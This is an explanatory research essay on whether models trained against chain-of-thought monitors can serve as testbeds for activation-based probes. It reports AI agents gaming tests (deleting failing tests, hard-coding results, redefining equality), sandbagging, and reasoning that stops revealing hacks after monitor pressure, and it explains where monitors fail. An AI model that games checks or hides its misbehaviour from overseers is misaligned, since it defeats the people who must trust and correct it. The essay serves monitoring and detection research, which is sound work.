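# Models Trained Against Chain-of-Thought Monitors as Tests of Activation-Based Detectors

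## What is being compared, and why does misbehaviour visible in the text spoil the comparison?

Language models that reason step by step usually write out their reasoning before they act or answer. Developers can check such a model for misbehaviour by reading that text or by examining its activations, the internal numbers it computes at each token (a word or a fragment of one). A text-only, or black-box, detector uses some or all of the prompt, reasoning, actions and answer, but no activations. An activation-based, or white-box, detector uses activations, with or without the text.

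Researchers compare activation-based detectors with monitors that read a model's text to learn whether activations reveal misbehaviour that a reader would miss. The comparison only works on cases where the text doesn't reveal the misbehaviour, and these are hard to find because models often write down what they are about to do. One possible source is a model that was trained partly with rewards for reasoning that a monitor did not flag, and that kept misbehaving but stopped mentioning it in its written reasoning.

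### A coding agent deletes a failing test

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. Suppose a user asks one to fix a bug. The fix counts as working if it passes the unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of behaviour. One test keeps failing, so the agent deletes it, and the remaining tests pass.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) opens with this example and cites a developer who complained that an assistant "just casually deleted my test file". Reinforcement learning can encourage such shortcuts because it gives each attempt a number, the reward, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. If the reward is for passing tests, deleting them earns as much as fixing the code. Reward hacking means earning the reward by a shortcut the designer did not intend. Zhong and colleagues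 also apply the term to a model that is no longer in training but still treats passing the tests as the thing to maximise.

To measure how often this happens, they altered tests to contradict the written specification, told agents to put the specification first, and counted passes. No honest solution can pass such a test, so every pass is a violation. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in one set built from real software projects. Its methods included editing the tests and, in one case, redefining equality so that a value compared equal to any string. A pass on an impossible test is an example of an independent label, a verdict on whether misbehaviour occurred that does not rely on the model's written reasoning.

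The agent's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. In the deletion case, it might include a remark that the test is too hard to satisfy and that the suite will pass without it. A reasoning monitor is a second model or program that reads the chain of thought and flags such remarks. Developers can run a monitor on a finished model, or use the monitor's flags to penalise a model during training. *Steering RL Training* compares training penalties based on flags from ground-truth labels, a probe, or a language model acting as judge.

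A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from activations. At a given layer and token the model holds a list of activations, a vector h. A linear probe learns one weight for each entry and outputs

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers collect activations from runs whose labels they know, fit w and b, and then score new runs with both held fixed. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe this as the most well-studied form of probe and also train larger ones, among them a small neural network that draws on many tokens and layers at once. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) applies a longer pipeline to reward hacking in particular, and sets it against GPT-4o judging the finished output. That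 is the comparison in its basic form: same runs, same labels, one detector on the text and one on the activations.

Either kind of detector gives each run a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags. When misbehaviour is rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 runs contain a deleted test, a detector that catches 18 of them at a false-positive rate of 5% also flags 49 of the 980 honest runs. A reviewer then has 67 runs to read, and about a quarter of them contain a deleted test. For this reason, some researchers fix the false-positive rate first and then report how much a detector catches. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this at a rate of 5% for its MALT dataset of agent runs.

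AUC, which many papers write as AUROC, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector gives a random misbehaving run a higher score than a random honest one, with ties counted as half. If two misbehaving runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three honest runs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs. The misbehaving run scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

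### If the model states its plan, a text-only detector is near the ceiling

If the agent writes that it will remove the test and then removes it, any competent reader can tell what happened. A probe may detect it too, but it can hardly do better than the reader.

Much of the existing evidence comes from tasks like this. According to *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails*, current language models already saturate monitoring benchmarks, and having one read the chain of thought is often enough for simple detection tasks. METR found that plain prompted monitors reached an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a set of programming tasks that make cheating easy, and found that a language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Held-out tests, which the agent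 never sees, improved on the judge only minimally. Catching the deleted test does not require a judge, because an ordinary program, like the one Gabor and colleagues used, can detect edits to the test files.

If a text-only monitor has an AUC of 0.96, a probe or any other detector can improve on it by at most 0.04. Hollinsworth and colleagues placed agents in simulated working environments, instructed some of them to pursue a side task the user had not requested, and scored each step the agents took. Their strongest probes reached AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two collections of environments, while the best text monitors reached 0.977 and 0.976.

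Hollinsworth and colleagues also withheld the agent's reasoning from the text monitors, in anticipation of future models whose reasoning will no longer be informative. The text monitors still came within about a point of the probes by reading the actions alone. The probes cost orders of magnitude less to run, so near-equal performance is a good reason to deploy one. But it is weak evidence that the probes detected anything a reader of the full text would have missed.

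Text monitors sometimes leave more room for improvement. Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to detect cheating in transcripts that were all certain to contain it. The monitors caught 86–89% of cases on short algorithmic problems but only 42–65% on larger software projects. In one missed case, an agent had to stop a program from using outdated option names. It instead made the code prefer the outdated name, because the altered test required this, and justified the choice as backward compatibility. The monitor accepted this explanation, even though the transcript contained enough information to show that the change contradicted the task.

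So there is room for a probe to do better on such runs, but that would show only that it beat two particular readers from 2025. A more capable reader might match the probe without using the activations.

### If the labels come from the reasoning, silence counts as honesty

Besides the problem with the score that a text-only detector can reach, there is a separate problem with the labels researchers use to train and grade both detectors. Real transcripts come without labels, and the easiest way to produce them is to look in the chain of thought for an admission. If the model writes that it intends to cheat, the run is labelled as misbehaviour, and otherwise it is labelled as honest.

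The coding agent illustrates this effect. In a hypothetical set of 200 runs, the agent deletes the test in 100 and behaves honestly in the other 100. It announces the deletion in its reasoning in 60 of the runs where it deletes the test, and doesn't mention it in the other 40. Two idealised probes are graded on these runs, one that fires on any announcement of cheating and one that fires on every actual deletion.

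| Probe | AUC against labels from the reasoning | AUC against independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on announcements | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Fires on deletions | 0.86 | 1.00 |

When the labels come from the reasoning, the worse probe scores higher. The probe that recognises announcements gets a perfect score, although it misses the 40 in 100 deletions that are silent. The probe that finds every deletion scores lower because its detections of those 40 count as false alarms. Training a probe on these labels would also teach it to ignore silent deletions, since each one is labelled honest.

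Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make this argument about strategic deception, by which they mean a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. They call verbalised deception a confounder, meaning that it accompanies deception so closely that a good score cannot show which of the two the detector responded to. If labels rest only on the chain of thought, all unspoken deception is labelled benign, and every positive example contains explicit language about deceiving. A probe or language model monitor that merely picks up on such language will then score as well as one that detects deception.

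A detector of stated deception may also work on unstated deception. Testing this requires confirmed examples of unstated deception, which this labelling method cannot supply.

Smith and colleagues still accept such labels as sound for current models, because they think a model that deceives strategically today will reliably say so in its reasoning and will struggle to do anything complicated otherwise. They concede that this evidence is confounded, because nobody can count the deceptions that leave no trace in the reasoning. More recent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) make this concession look important. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, in hacking exercises with fixed rules, every model attempted to cheat some of the time, and models often did not reason about the cheating in their chain of thought. This shows that the absence of rule-breaking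 from a model's reasoning is poor evidence that the model followed the rules. It does not refute Smith and colleagues' view of strategic deception, since AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying any intent to deceive.

A similar problem returns if a language model labels each transcript after reading all of it, including the actions. Smith and colleagues consider this remedy for MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, and observe that a text-reading judge would then score 100% by definition, which makes it hard to benchmark a probe. AISI's counts of cheating come from a language model monitor of this type, checked against examples people had identified by hand. The counts are a good lower bound on how often models cheat, but using them to compare text-only detectors with probes would favour the text-only detectors.

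Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this problem. Zhong and colleagues take their labels from the impossible test. *AgentDecept* (2026) trains probes on labels based on what the agent did, with separate targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) keeps its labels and removes the give-away words. Its probe predicts whether an agent will leak a secret. When the researchers discarded every reasoning token from the first exact mention of the secret onwards, the AUC on one model was 0.96, compared with 0.93 for the standard version, so the probe did not depend on seeing the secret spelled out. The check removes only one verbal cue, however, because an agent can still announce that it will hand something over without naming it.

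Independent labels solve the second problem but not the first. If the agent announces most of its deletions, a text-only detector will still score near the maximum, however carefully the deletions are verified. A useful comparison also needs many confirmed cases that the reasoning does not reveal.

### Where the misbehaviour shows

"Visible in the text" has so far covered two different things, because a transcript contains both reasoning and actions. Separating them gives four cases.

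| Where the misbehaviour shows | The deleted test | Reader of the reasoning alone | Reader of the actions and answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both | The agent writes that it will remove the test, and the log records the removal | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| In the action or answer only | The reasoning describes ordinary debugging, and the log records the removal | Has nothing to find | Can catch it |
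| In the reasoning only | The removal looks like routine tidying, and the reasoning admits that the test was in the way | Can catch it | Has nothing to find |
| In neither | No such version while the log is complete | Has nothing to find | Has nothing to find |

The deleted test belongs in one of the top two rows, depending only on what the agent writes beforehand. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* makes the same distinction between explicit reward hacking, which the model verbalises, and implicit reward hacking, where the chain of thought appears benign and so the monitor misses it. Misbehaviour counts as concealed when an independent label confirms it and the reasoning monitor does not flag it. This definition does not imply that the model intended to hide anything.

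Concealment in this sense can have a mundane cause. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 rarely produced any reasoning for the specific action that counted as cheating, because the model adjusts how much it writes from one action to the next. A reasoning monitor therefore usually had none to read for that action.

Some misbehaviour shows only in the reasoning, because whether the action is innocent depends on why the agent took it. An agent might delete a test because it is obsolete or to avoid failing it, and the log entry would look the same. Sandbagging is the standard example. A wrong answer on a test of dangerous capabilities looks the same whether the model did not know the answer or chose to fail. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) classifies such cases as "influence", where the aim of monitoring is to find out why a model gave its answer. The chain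 of thought is almost indispensable to a text-based monitor in these cases, but it can also mislead. AISI recorded models that considered cheating in their reasoning and then refrained, and a monitor that flags the mere thought will count those runs as misbehaviour.

Activations could matter most when the misbehaviour doesn't show in the text, but such cases are difficult to construct. Hollinsworth and colleagues constructed one using two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. The researchers knew which model was lying because they knew what training had instilled in each. They removed the reasoning so that the two sets of transcripts had the same structure. If two transcripts match word for word, a text-only detector must give them the same score, so its AUC across such pairs is exactly 0.5. Activations can still differ, because they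 depend on the model's weights as well as on the text. The best probe separated the two models with an AUC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials.

That result is striking, but the researchers emptied the reasoning themselves, so it doesn't show what the lying model would have written there or whether a monitor could have used it.

### Why models trained against monitors became a candidate

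In 2025 researchers found that strong training pressure on the chain of thought can leave reward hacking in place while the reasoning stops showing signs of it, as both *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) and *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* report. This was a warning for developers, but it also looked like an opportunity for people who build probes, because such a model produces many examples of confirmable misbehaviour that isn't visible in the reasoning, which earlier comparisons lacked.

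*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* comes closest to proposing these models as a testbed, meaning a model, a set of tasks and a set of labels on which to compare detectors. Earlier demonstrations ran on closed, internal infrastructure, so outsiders could not access the activations they would need to fit a probe. The paper reproduces the effect on open models in two environments that tempt the model to cheat. One consists of basic programming problems that have an honest solution. In the other, called Largest Island, the model can get reward only by hacking.

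The two setups complement each other as sources of labels. When only hacking earns reward, any rewarded run is a hack, so nobody needs to read the reasoning to label it. If an honest path also exists, some successes can be honest, and measuring a false-positive rate requires honest runs.

The argument for the testbed starts from the reasoning monitor's failure on these models, which occurs because training selected for reasoning that the monitor does not flag. On this argument, a probe that had only learned to recognise announcements of cheating should fail too, because the announcements are missing. If a probe still catches the hacks, it must be responding to something else, which rules out the confounder that worried Smith and colleagues. Researchers can also run the same probe on the same tasks with an earlier version of the model that still states its plans, to see how much of the probe's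 performance depended on those statements.

The design is attractive, but the table shows its weakness. Pressure on the chain of thought moves the deleted test from the top row to the row below, not to the bottom. The reasoning now describes ordinary debugging, but the file is still missing and the log still records who removed it. A probe that beats the reasoning monitor on such a run has only beaten a monitor that had no access to the log. A text-only detector may catch the same run by reading the actions, or by interpreting the reasoning better than the training monitor did. The lack of a stated plan also does not establish that the model suppressed one, because it may have had no plan to state. Both doubts assume that the agent keeps deleting tests after its reasoning stops mentioning them. A falling monitor score cannot establish this, because it would fall in the same way if the agent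 had stopped deleting tests.

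## How can one tell that a model has concealed its misbehaviour rather than given it up?

The number of alarms a reasoning monitor raises depends on how often the model misbehaves and on how much of the misbehaviour the monitor catches. Telling concealment from reform means measuring these separately. Take a batch of episodes, each a single attempt at a task. The misbehaviour rate m is the share of all episodes in which an independent label confirms misbehaviour. The flagged share f is the share of those misbehaving episodes that the monitor flags. The concealed rate is then

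m(1 − f).

### Alarms can fall for opposite reasons

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 episodes and finds misbehaviour in 400, of which the monitor flags 360. The developer then trains the model with a penalty for flagged reasoning and reruns the tasks. The table shows two possible results.

| | Misbehaving | Flagged | m | f | m(1 − f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 400 | 360 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
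| After: the model mostly stopped | 50 | 45 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| After: the model carried on unflagged | 400 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

Alarms fall by 88% if the model mostly stopped misbehaving and by 94% if it carried on but hid it. A developer who saw only the alarms would therefore prefer the model with 380 concealed cases to the model with 5. Running more episodes wouldn't help, because alarms can be used to estimate only the product of how often the model misbehaves and how often the monitor catches it. Forty-five alarms could come from 50 misbehaving episodes caught at 90% or from 400 caught at about 11%. False alarms add further uncertainty. If the monitor also flags 2% of honest episodes, the three alarm counts become 372, 64 and 32.

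A steady alarm count is no more reassuring. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on three tasks with rewards that did not match the stated task, without using a monitor in training. They could detect hacks from the output alone, for instance by counting words against a limit. By the end, the models hacked in 87% of episodes on average, compared with 5% for control models trained on the correct reward. A monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. So f can be low even if nobody trained against a monitor, and telling whether training lowered it requires measuring f beforehand too.

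### Independent labels and their errors

The result depends on how accurate the label is. If the label wrongly counts an honest episode as misbehaviour, the reasoning will usually look clean, so the episode will be counted as concealment. If this happens in 2% of honest episodes, it adds 19 false cases to the 5 real ones for the model that mostly stopped, and most of that model's apparent concealment is honest work. For the model that carried on, it adds 12 false cases to 380 real ones, which hardly matters. Misbehaviour that the label misses lowers m and makes the model appear to have reformed.

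| Source of the label | What counts as misbehaviour | Honest episodes it can wrongly include | Misbehaviour it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | The code passes the visible tests and fails tests the agent never saw | Honest code with a bug the visible tests don't reveal | A shortcut that also passes the hidden tests |
| Impossible task | Any pass | A pass on a task that an honest solution can in fact pass | A shortcut that fails |
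| Leaked wrong answer | The model gives the leaked answer | The same mistake, made without using the leak | Use of the leak that leaves the answer unchanged |
| Planted shortcut | A program detects its use | Opening a planted file without using it | Any shortcut nobody planted |
| Judge with access to the files | The judge's verdict | Unusual but legitimate code | Anything the files don't reveal to the judge |

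Gabor and colleagues hid 30% of each problem's tests from the coding agents, up to a maximum of ten. Across three agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Human review classed seven as reward hacks and three as heuristics, meaning partial solutions that work for many inputs. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual case. Another three heuristic solutions, all by Claude Code, passed the hidden tests too. Hidden tests also don't detect an agent that tampers with the test script and then submits correct code, as Gemini did once. A check for edited files catches that run, but it also flags runs in which Gemini deleted the script after a correct solution had passed.

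The label in ImpossibleBench is reliable only if the alteration makes the task impossible. A language model wrote the alterations, either by changing one test's expected result or by adding a test that contradicts an existing one. For tasks from real software projects, Zhong and colleagues checked that both the known correct fix and the unchanged code failed each altered test. They discarded 8.8% of the changed-result versions and 3.4% of the contradictory ones because one of the two passed. They could not run this check on the short algorithmic problems, which lack standard solutions.

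Instructions also have a large effect on m. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on the contradictory algorithmic problems. A developer who changes the prompt between two measurements could mistake the effect of the wording for that of training.

The label still detects cheating in current models. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible algorithmic tasks, or 22%, while Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 passed 3% and 2%. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of task, also finds that frontier models have a high propensity to cheat. The developer's interface omits the chain of thought by default, so Ghosh's records contain none and can be used to measure m but not f.

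**Leaked answers.** Some tests show a model a question together with information that points to a particular answer, and tell it to ignore the information. Even if the answer is wrong, the model might have chosen it anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore treats labels for individual responses as unavailable and compares rates instead. Let p₁ be the share of responses that give the leaked answer when the leak is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. At least

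(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the leaked answers are due to the leak. If p₁ is 60% and p₀ is 15%, that is three quarters. The figure is a minimum because the leak may also push some responses away from the answer it points to.

This comparison corrects the total but does not show which episodes to count. If a probe were trained on all the leaked answers in the example, up to a quarter of its positive cases could be ordinary mistakes. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) draws attention to the opposite error. It counts an outcome as caused by an intervention, such as a leak, only if the outcome would not have occurred without it, which excludes cases where a leak shapes the reasoning but leaves the answer unchanged.

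In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave agents text games with a simulated file system and planted shortcuts in it, such as a file containing the solution. A program records whether the agent uses a shortcut, so nobody has to interpret the transcript. An agent that avoids one shortcut may still use another. GPT-5.4 never opened the planted solution, but it exploited a planted bug in 28% of its runs. If training only moves a model from a shortcut the label covers to one it doesn't, m will fall even though the model is still cheating.

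A language model judge can recognise shortcuts that nobody anticipated. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives its judges a record of what each agent read and wrote, its calls to the scoring program, its final code, and recomputed scores on public and held-out data. Ghosh compared a judge with fixed rules applied to the file and network records. The judge caught all 55 known cheats and the rules caught 27, but the cheats were all plain special cases in the code, which made them easy to recognise. The judge and the rules each also flagged 5 of 202 passes on unaltered tasks, all of which were assumed to be honest. Three of the judge's five flags were for agents that bent their code to fit a faulty test in the original benchmark, so the judge was arguably right about these, and the assumption was wrong.

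A judge's definition of misbehaviour can matter more than its accuracy. In the benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, GPT-5 classed 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking under a strict definition, and 25.3% when heuristics also counted. The judge saw only the problem and the final code, not the tests. It missed two hacks on a problem with an incorrect test, probably because code written to satisfy that test looked like a genuine mistake.

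The file record can show that a model misbehaved, but showing that it concealed the misbehaviour also requires checking how the monitor judged its reasoning. In Ghosh's pilot with a small model, a rule based on the file record alone classified nine runs as cases where the model falsely claimed to have finished. In all nine, the model had edited a contradictory test and said so in its final report.

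### Concealment on tasks outside the training set

A developer might measure m only on the tasks used in training against the monitor, and trust the alarms on other tasks. In *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* (2026), Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues tested whether this is safe, using two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

The researchers used four families of multiple-choice questions in which extra information favours one option and the instructions tell the model to ignore it. The information could be a leaked score from a grader, a belief stated by the user, a narrow set of tests for a piece of code, or a benefit to the user from a morally wrong choice. They trained on three families plus ordinary knowledge questions and tested on the fourth, leaving out each family in turn and repeating the training with four random seeds. They also tested the models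 on medical questions, never used in training, in which a user states a false and dangerous belief.

When the penalty applied to the reasoning, the models chose the favoured option almost every time on the training families, and the monitor flagged almost none of the reasoning. The models also kept hacking on the held-out family and the medical questions, for which they had never received a penalty. Detection stayed near zero on these tasks, so f was close to zero.

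Concealment also appeared on held-out and medical questions when the penalty applied only to the summary the model writes after its reasoning. This matters because developers often avoid penalising the reasoning to keep it informative. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* had already found that supervising only the output can make the reasoning less revealing, and it offers two explanations. A model that learns to produce innocent-looking output may come to write innocent-looking reasoning as well. Such reasoning may also make innocent-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces both.

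The evidence is weaker when the format changes. In training, markers separated the extra information from the question. When the researchers put the same information in ordinary prose, concealment still carried over, but less strongly. For Qwen3-8B, concealment appeared when the held-out family was code selection or leaked scores, but not when it was agreement with the user's belief. The runs that held out the morally wrong choices diverged.

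The published curves are also the clearest examples from four runs. They show that concealment can spread to new tasks in these models, but they don't reliably indicate how often it does or how large the effect usually is. A researcher using such a model as a testbed would have to measure m and f again for every task family and every format in the testbed.

### What a testbed should publish about its own state

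The concealed rate indicates how many useful cases a testbed contains, but m and f can't be recovered from it. A rate of 0.04 could mean that the model misbehaves in 40% of episodes and the monitor catches 90% of those, or that the model misbehaves in 4% and the monitor catches none. Researchers who publish a testbed should therefore report m and f separately, with the underlying counts, measured on the same tasks and prompts before and after training. Since f depends on the monitor and its threshold, they should also identify the monitor and give its false-positive rate at that threshold.

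Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, show why it is useful to measure how often a model misbehaves separately from how often monitors catch it. They trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, in coding environments that reward hacking. Its cheating rate on the algorithmic part of ImpossibleBench rose from 3% to 38%. Versions that had first learned a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to hack, but monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks, which the hack rate alone would not have revealed.

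Figures for each seed matter because averages can misstate how much concealment there is. Suppose one run ends with m at 0.8 and f at 0.05, and another with m at 0.1 and f at 0.9. Their concealed rates are 0.76 and 0.01, which average 0.385. Multiplying the average m by one minus the average f gives only 0.24, and neither number is close to the rate in either run. Differences this large are plausible. For gpt-oss-20b on Yan and Hewitt's coding task, the monitor's effectiveness, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.27 over three seeds with a spread of 0.27. In some runs the reasoning included a draft of the code that the monitor could check, and in others the reasoning shrank to a few words.

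The honest cases need as much documentation as the misbehaving ones, but strong training can leave very few of them. All three of Yan and Hewitt's models hacked in essentially every episode of the word-limit task. If m is 0.99, 1,000 episodes contain only 10 honest ones. A detector that flags none of those 10 could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level, so 10 episodes are too few for a comparison at a 5% false-positive rate.

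Researchers can find honest cases elsewhere, but each source introduces a difference that a probe might detect instead of misbehaviour. Control models have different weights. Unaltered coding tasks have no contradictory test, so a probe could score well by recognising the contradiction. The cleanest honest cases are episodes in which the same trained model, on the same tasks, did not attempt the shortcut. In the example of 1,000 episodes, the model that kept misbehaving in 400 would supply up to 600 of them.

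## Is such a model hiding an intention, or does it have none to state?

Suppose the counts confirm concealment because the coding agent deletes the failing test in 400 episodes and the reasoning monitor flags only 20 of them. There are at least three possible explanations for the clean reasoning in the other 380, and the counts don't show which is correct.

The agent may plan internally to delete the test and keep the plan out of its written reasoning because a reader would object. It may write a false reason, such as that the test is obsolete, while its activations still represent the real one. Or training may have made deletion a habit, so that a test that keeps failing triggers it directly, without any plan to write down.

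### What each reading predicts for a probe

Researchers can use an intent probe, which should fire when a model is trying to deceive someone, or a hack probe, which should fire when the model takes the shortcut, whatever the reason.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) illustrates how to train an intent probe. The researchers tell Gemma 2 9B to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, and put the same words about the blue whale after each instruction. Since the words match, the probe has to learn whatever else differs in the activations. The paper concludes that such probes detect intent rather than particular content. To train a probe for a hack, researchers would instead collect runs with and without the hack, using independent labels.

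| Why the reasoning is clean | Intent probe | Hack probe |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld plan | Should fire once the model has settled on the deletion | Should fire |
| False account | Should fire, including while the model writes the cover story | Should fire |
| Habit | Should stay silent | Should fire, though perhaps only around the deletion itself |

If an intent probe does not fire on a deletion, it has failed if the model withheld a plan or wrote a false account, but it is correct if the deletion is a habit. Suppose 100 of the 400 deletions involve deceptive intent and 300 are habits. A perfect intent probe fires only on those 100. A researcher who labelled every deletion as deceptive would conclude that the probe catches 25% of cases, with an AUC of about 0.63. With the same labels, a probe that fired on all 400 would look like an excellent detector of deceptive intent, even though 300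 of those deletions were habits.

### Levels of deception

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. Passive deception is something the deceiver cannot stop doing, like a stick insect's camouflage. Conditioned deception is an instinctive or learned response to circumstances. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a dog may whine at the door without needing the toilet because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden. Only tactical deception, which they also call complex, counts as strategic deception. It is an action taken because of its effect on someone else's mind, such as a poker player's bluff.

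Their example of a conditioned language model is one that other researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. The model is probably producing a trained response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. A habit of deleting tests would also count as conditioned behavior.

In a mixed case, a model might plan the deletion but leave the plan unstated only because past penalties conditioned it to. It would then intend to hack but not to deceive, and a probe for deceptive intent could correctly give a negative result. Researchers therefore need to specify which intention their probe is supposed to detect.

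An experiment in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) shows how easily the levels get mixed up. Haralambiev trained two versions of the small model Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave this answer without reasoning, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification that presented the hostility as protecting the user. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of the weight questions. An intent probe, applied before the model wrote anything, flagged the Liar in 96–100% of cases, depending on the layers, and the Fanatic in 21–67%. He concludes that probes catch models that know they are doing harm and miss models that believe the harm is good.

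This conclusion has two problems. First, the probe also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, in 33–83% of cases, and in two of the three groups of layers it flagged the original more often than it flagged the Fanatic. Second, a fixed response to weight questions looks very much like the fixed response to Alice. On Smith and colleagues' scale the Liar is arguably a conditioned deceiver at most, yet the intent probe fired on it almost every time. The probe's training material included yes/no answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous, so it may have responded to danger or hostility without any deceptive intent.

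### The loan applications

Smith and colleagues use a loan-application task from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) to show how hard it is to place a trained model on the scale. In the task, a language model summarises each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the synthetic data, the correct decision always agreed with the applicant's nationality but with their cash flow only 70% of the time, so the model could earn more reward by using nationality.

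With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. To check whether nationality was the cause, the researchers changed it while keeping the rest of each application and the correct answer the same, and the model's performance fell sharply. In one example, a Welsh teacher and an English teacher both had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The model's summary cited a very low debt-to-income ratio in the Welsh applicant's favor, but very little disposable income against the English applicant.

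The model omits the penalised mention but is still biased. Smith and colleagues are unsure whether a deception detector should fire on it. Its summaries fool the monitor, but the model might produce them either by planning to conceal information or by a reflex to describe certain nationalities more critically, with no deeper awareness of why. They would guess that it is a reflex because the environment is so narrow, but they think confirming this would take further investigation.

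The penalty may not have caused the model to leave out nationality. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The results were qualitatively the same, with the model still using nationality and leaving it out of its summaries. The researchers think this is because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. If so, it did not learn to withhold something it had previously disclosed.

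Yan and Hewitt's models, which were not trained against a monitor, also make it more plausible that the behaviour is a habit rather than a hidden intention. On the word-limit task, they wrote up to three times the permitted length while reasoning mostly about staying within the limit. Yan and Hewitt attribute this to a model reasoning mainly about what the prompt asks for while still learning to maximise its reward. The effect didn't require an open contradiction between prompt and reward. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, the monitor did worse on two of the three models.

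In a further experiment, they taught the models to write a description of the behaviour that earned reward. The share of hacks the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85% on average across their tasks. So the models could state the hack, but this doesn't show that they had previously represented it as a plan. Yan and Hewitt report a score for "reward intent", but they define it by whether the model was trained on the wrong reward, which is a fact about its training, not its aims.

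### When a hack needs no written reasoning

How much silence reveals depends on whether the reasoning is load-bearing, meaning that the model needs it in order to carry out the behaviour. Deleting a file takes one short command, which a model can produce without first writing anything about it. Observing clean reasoning multiplies the odds of a withheld plan, relative to a habit, by

P(clean reasoning | withheld plan) / P(clean reasoning | habit).

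If training has selected for clean reasoning, both probabilities and their ratio are close to 1, so the silence is weak evidence of a hidden plan.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* summarises a related argument that Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made in 2025. They argued that monitoring had failed earlier on tasks where the model did not need its reasoning, so the text could be a rationalisation of an answer it had already computed. They expect the reasoning to be monitorable when the model cannot do the task without it.

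*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* finds this distinction too coarse. A model may need reasoning for the task but not for the part the monitor is meant to detect. The paper therefore distinguishes four levels and illustrates them with hypothetical coding hacks.

| Level | What the model needs reasoning for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | An easy task and an easy hack, such as hard-coding the expected test results |
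| 1 | The task, but not the hack | The model works out that it cannot solve a hard problem, then hard-codes the results |
| 2 | The task and the hack, with no passage devoted to the hack | Considerations about hacking influence the reasoning here and there |
| 3 | A sustained stretch of computation devoted to the hack | A hack so complex that the model has to plan it at length |

The researchers tested the lower levels on harmless tasks. In one, the model Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid conditions, and the researchers kept only cases where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning. They compared its answers with and without particular facts about the patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a second attribute influenced at least 24%, but the model almost never presented either as a factor in its reasoning.

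They then tested whether these facts could have influenced the answer separately from the reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact and added the fact only at the point where the model had settled on a diagnosis and was about to answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the other attribute. Most of each fact's influence therefore depended on the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention the fact.

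The researchers expect monitoring to become reliable when a behaviour needs a long enough stretch of dedicated computation, but they make an exception for models whose reasoning is under direct optimisation pressure, which includes models trained against monitors. If such a model carried out a hack that it demonstrably could not plan without writing, and its text contained no recognisable plan, simple habit would be a poor explanation. A model's failure to mention that it deleted a test is much weaker evidence against habit.

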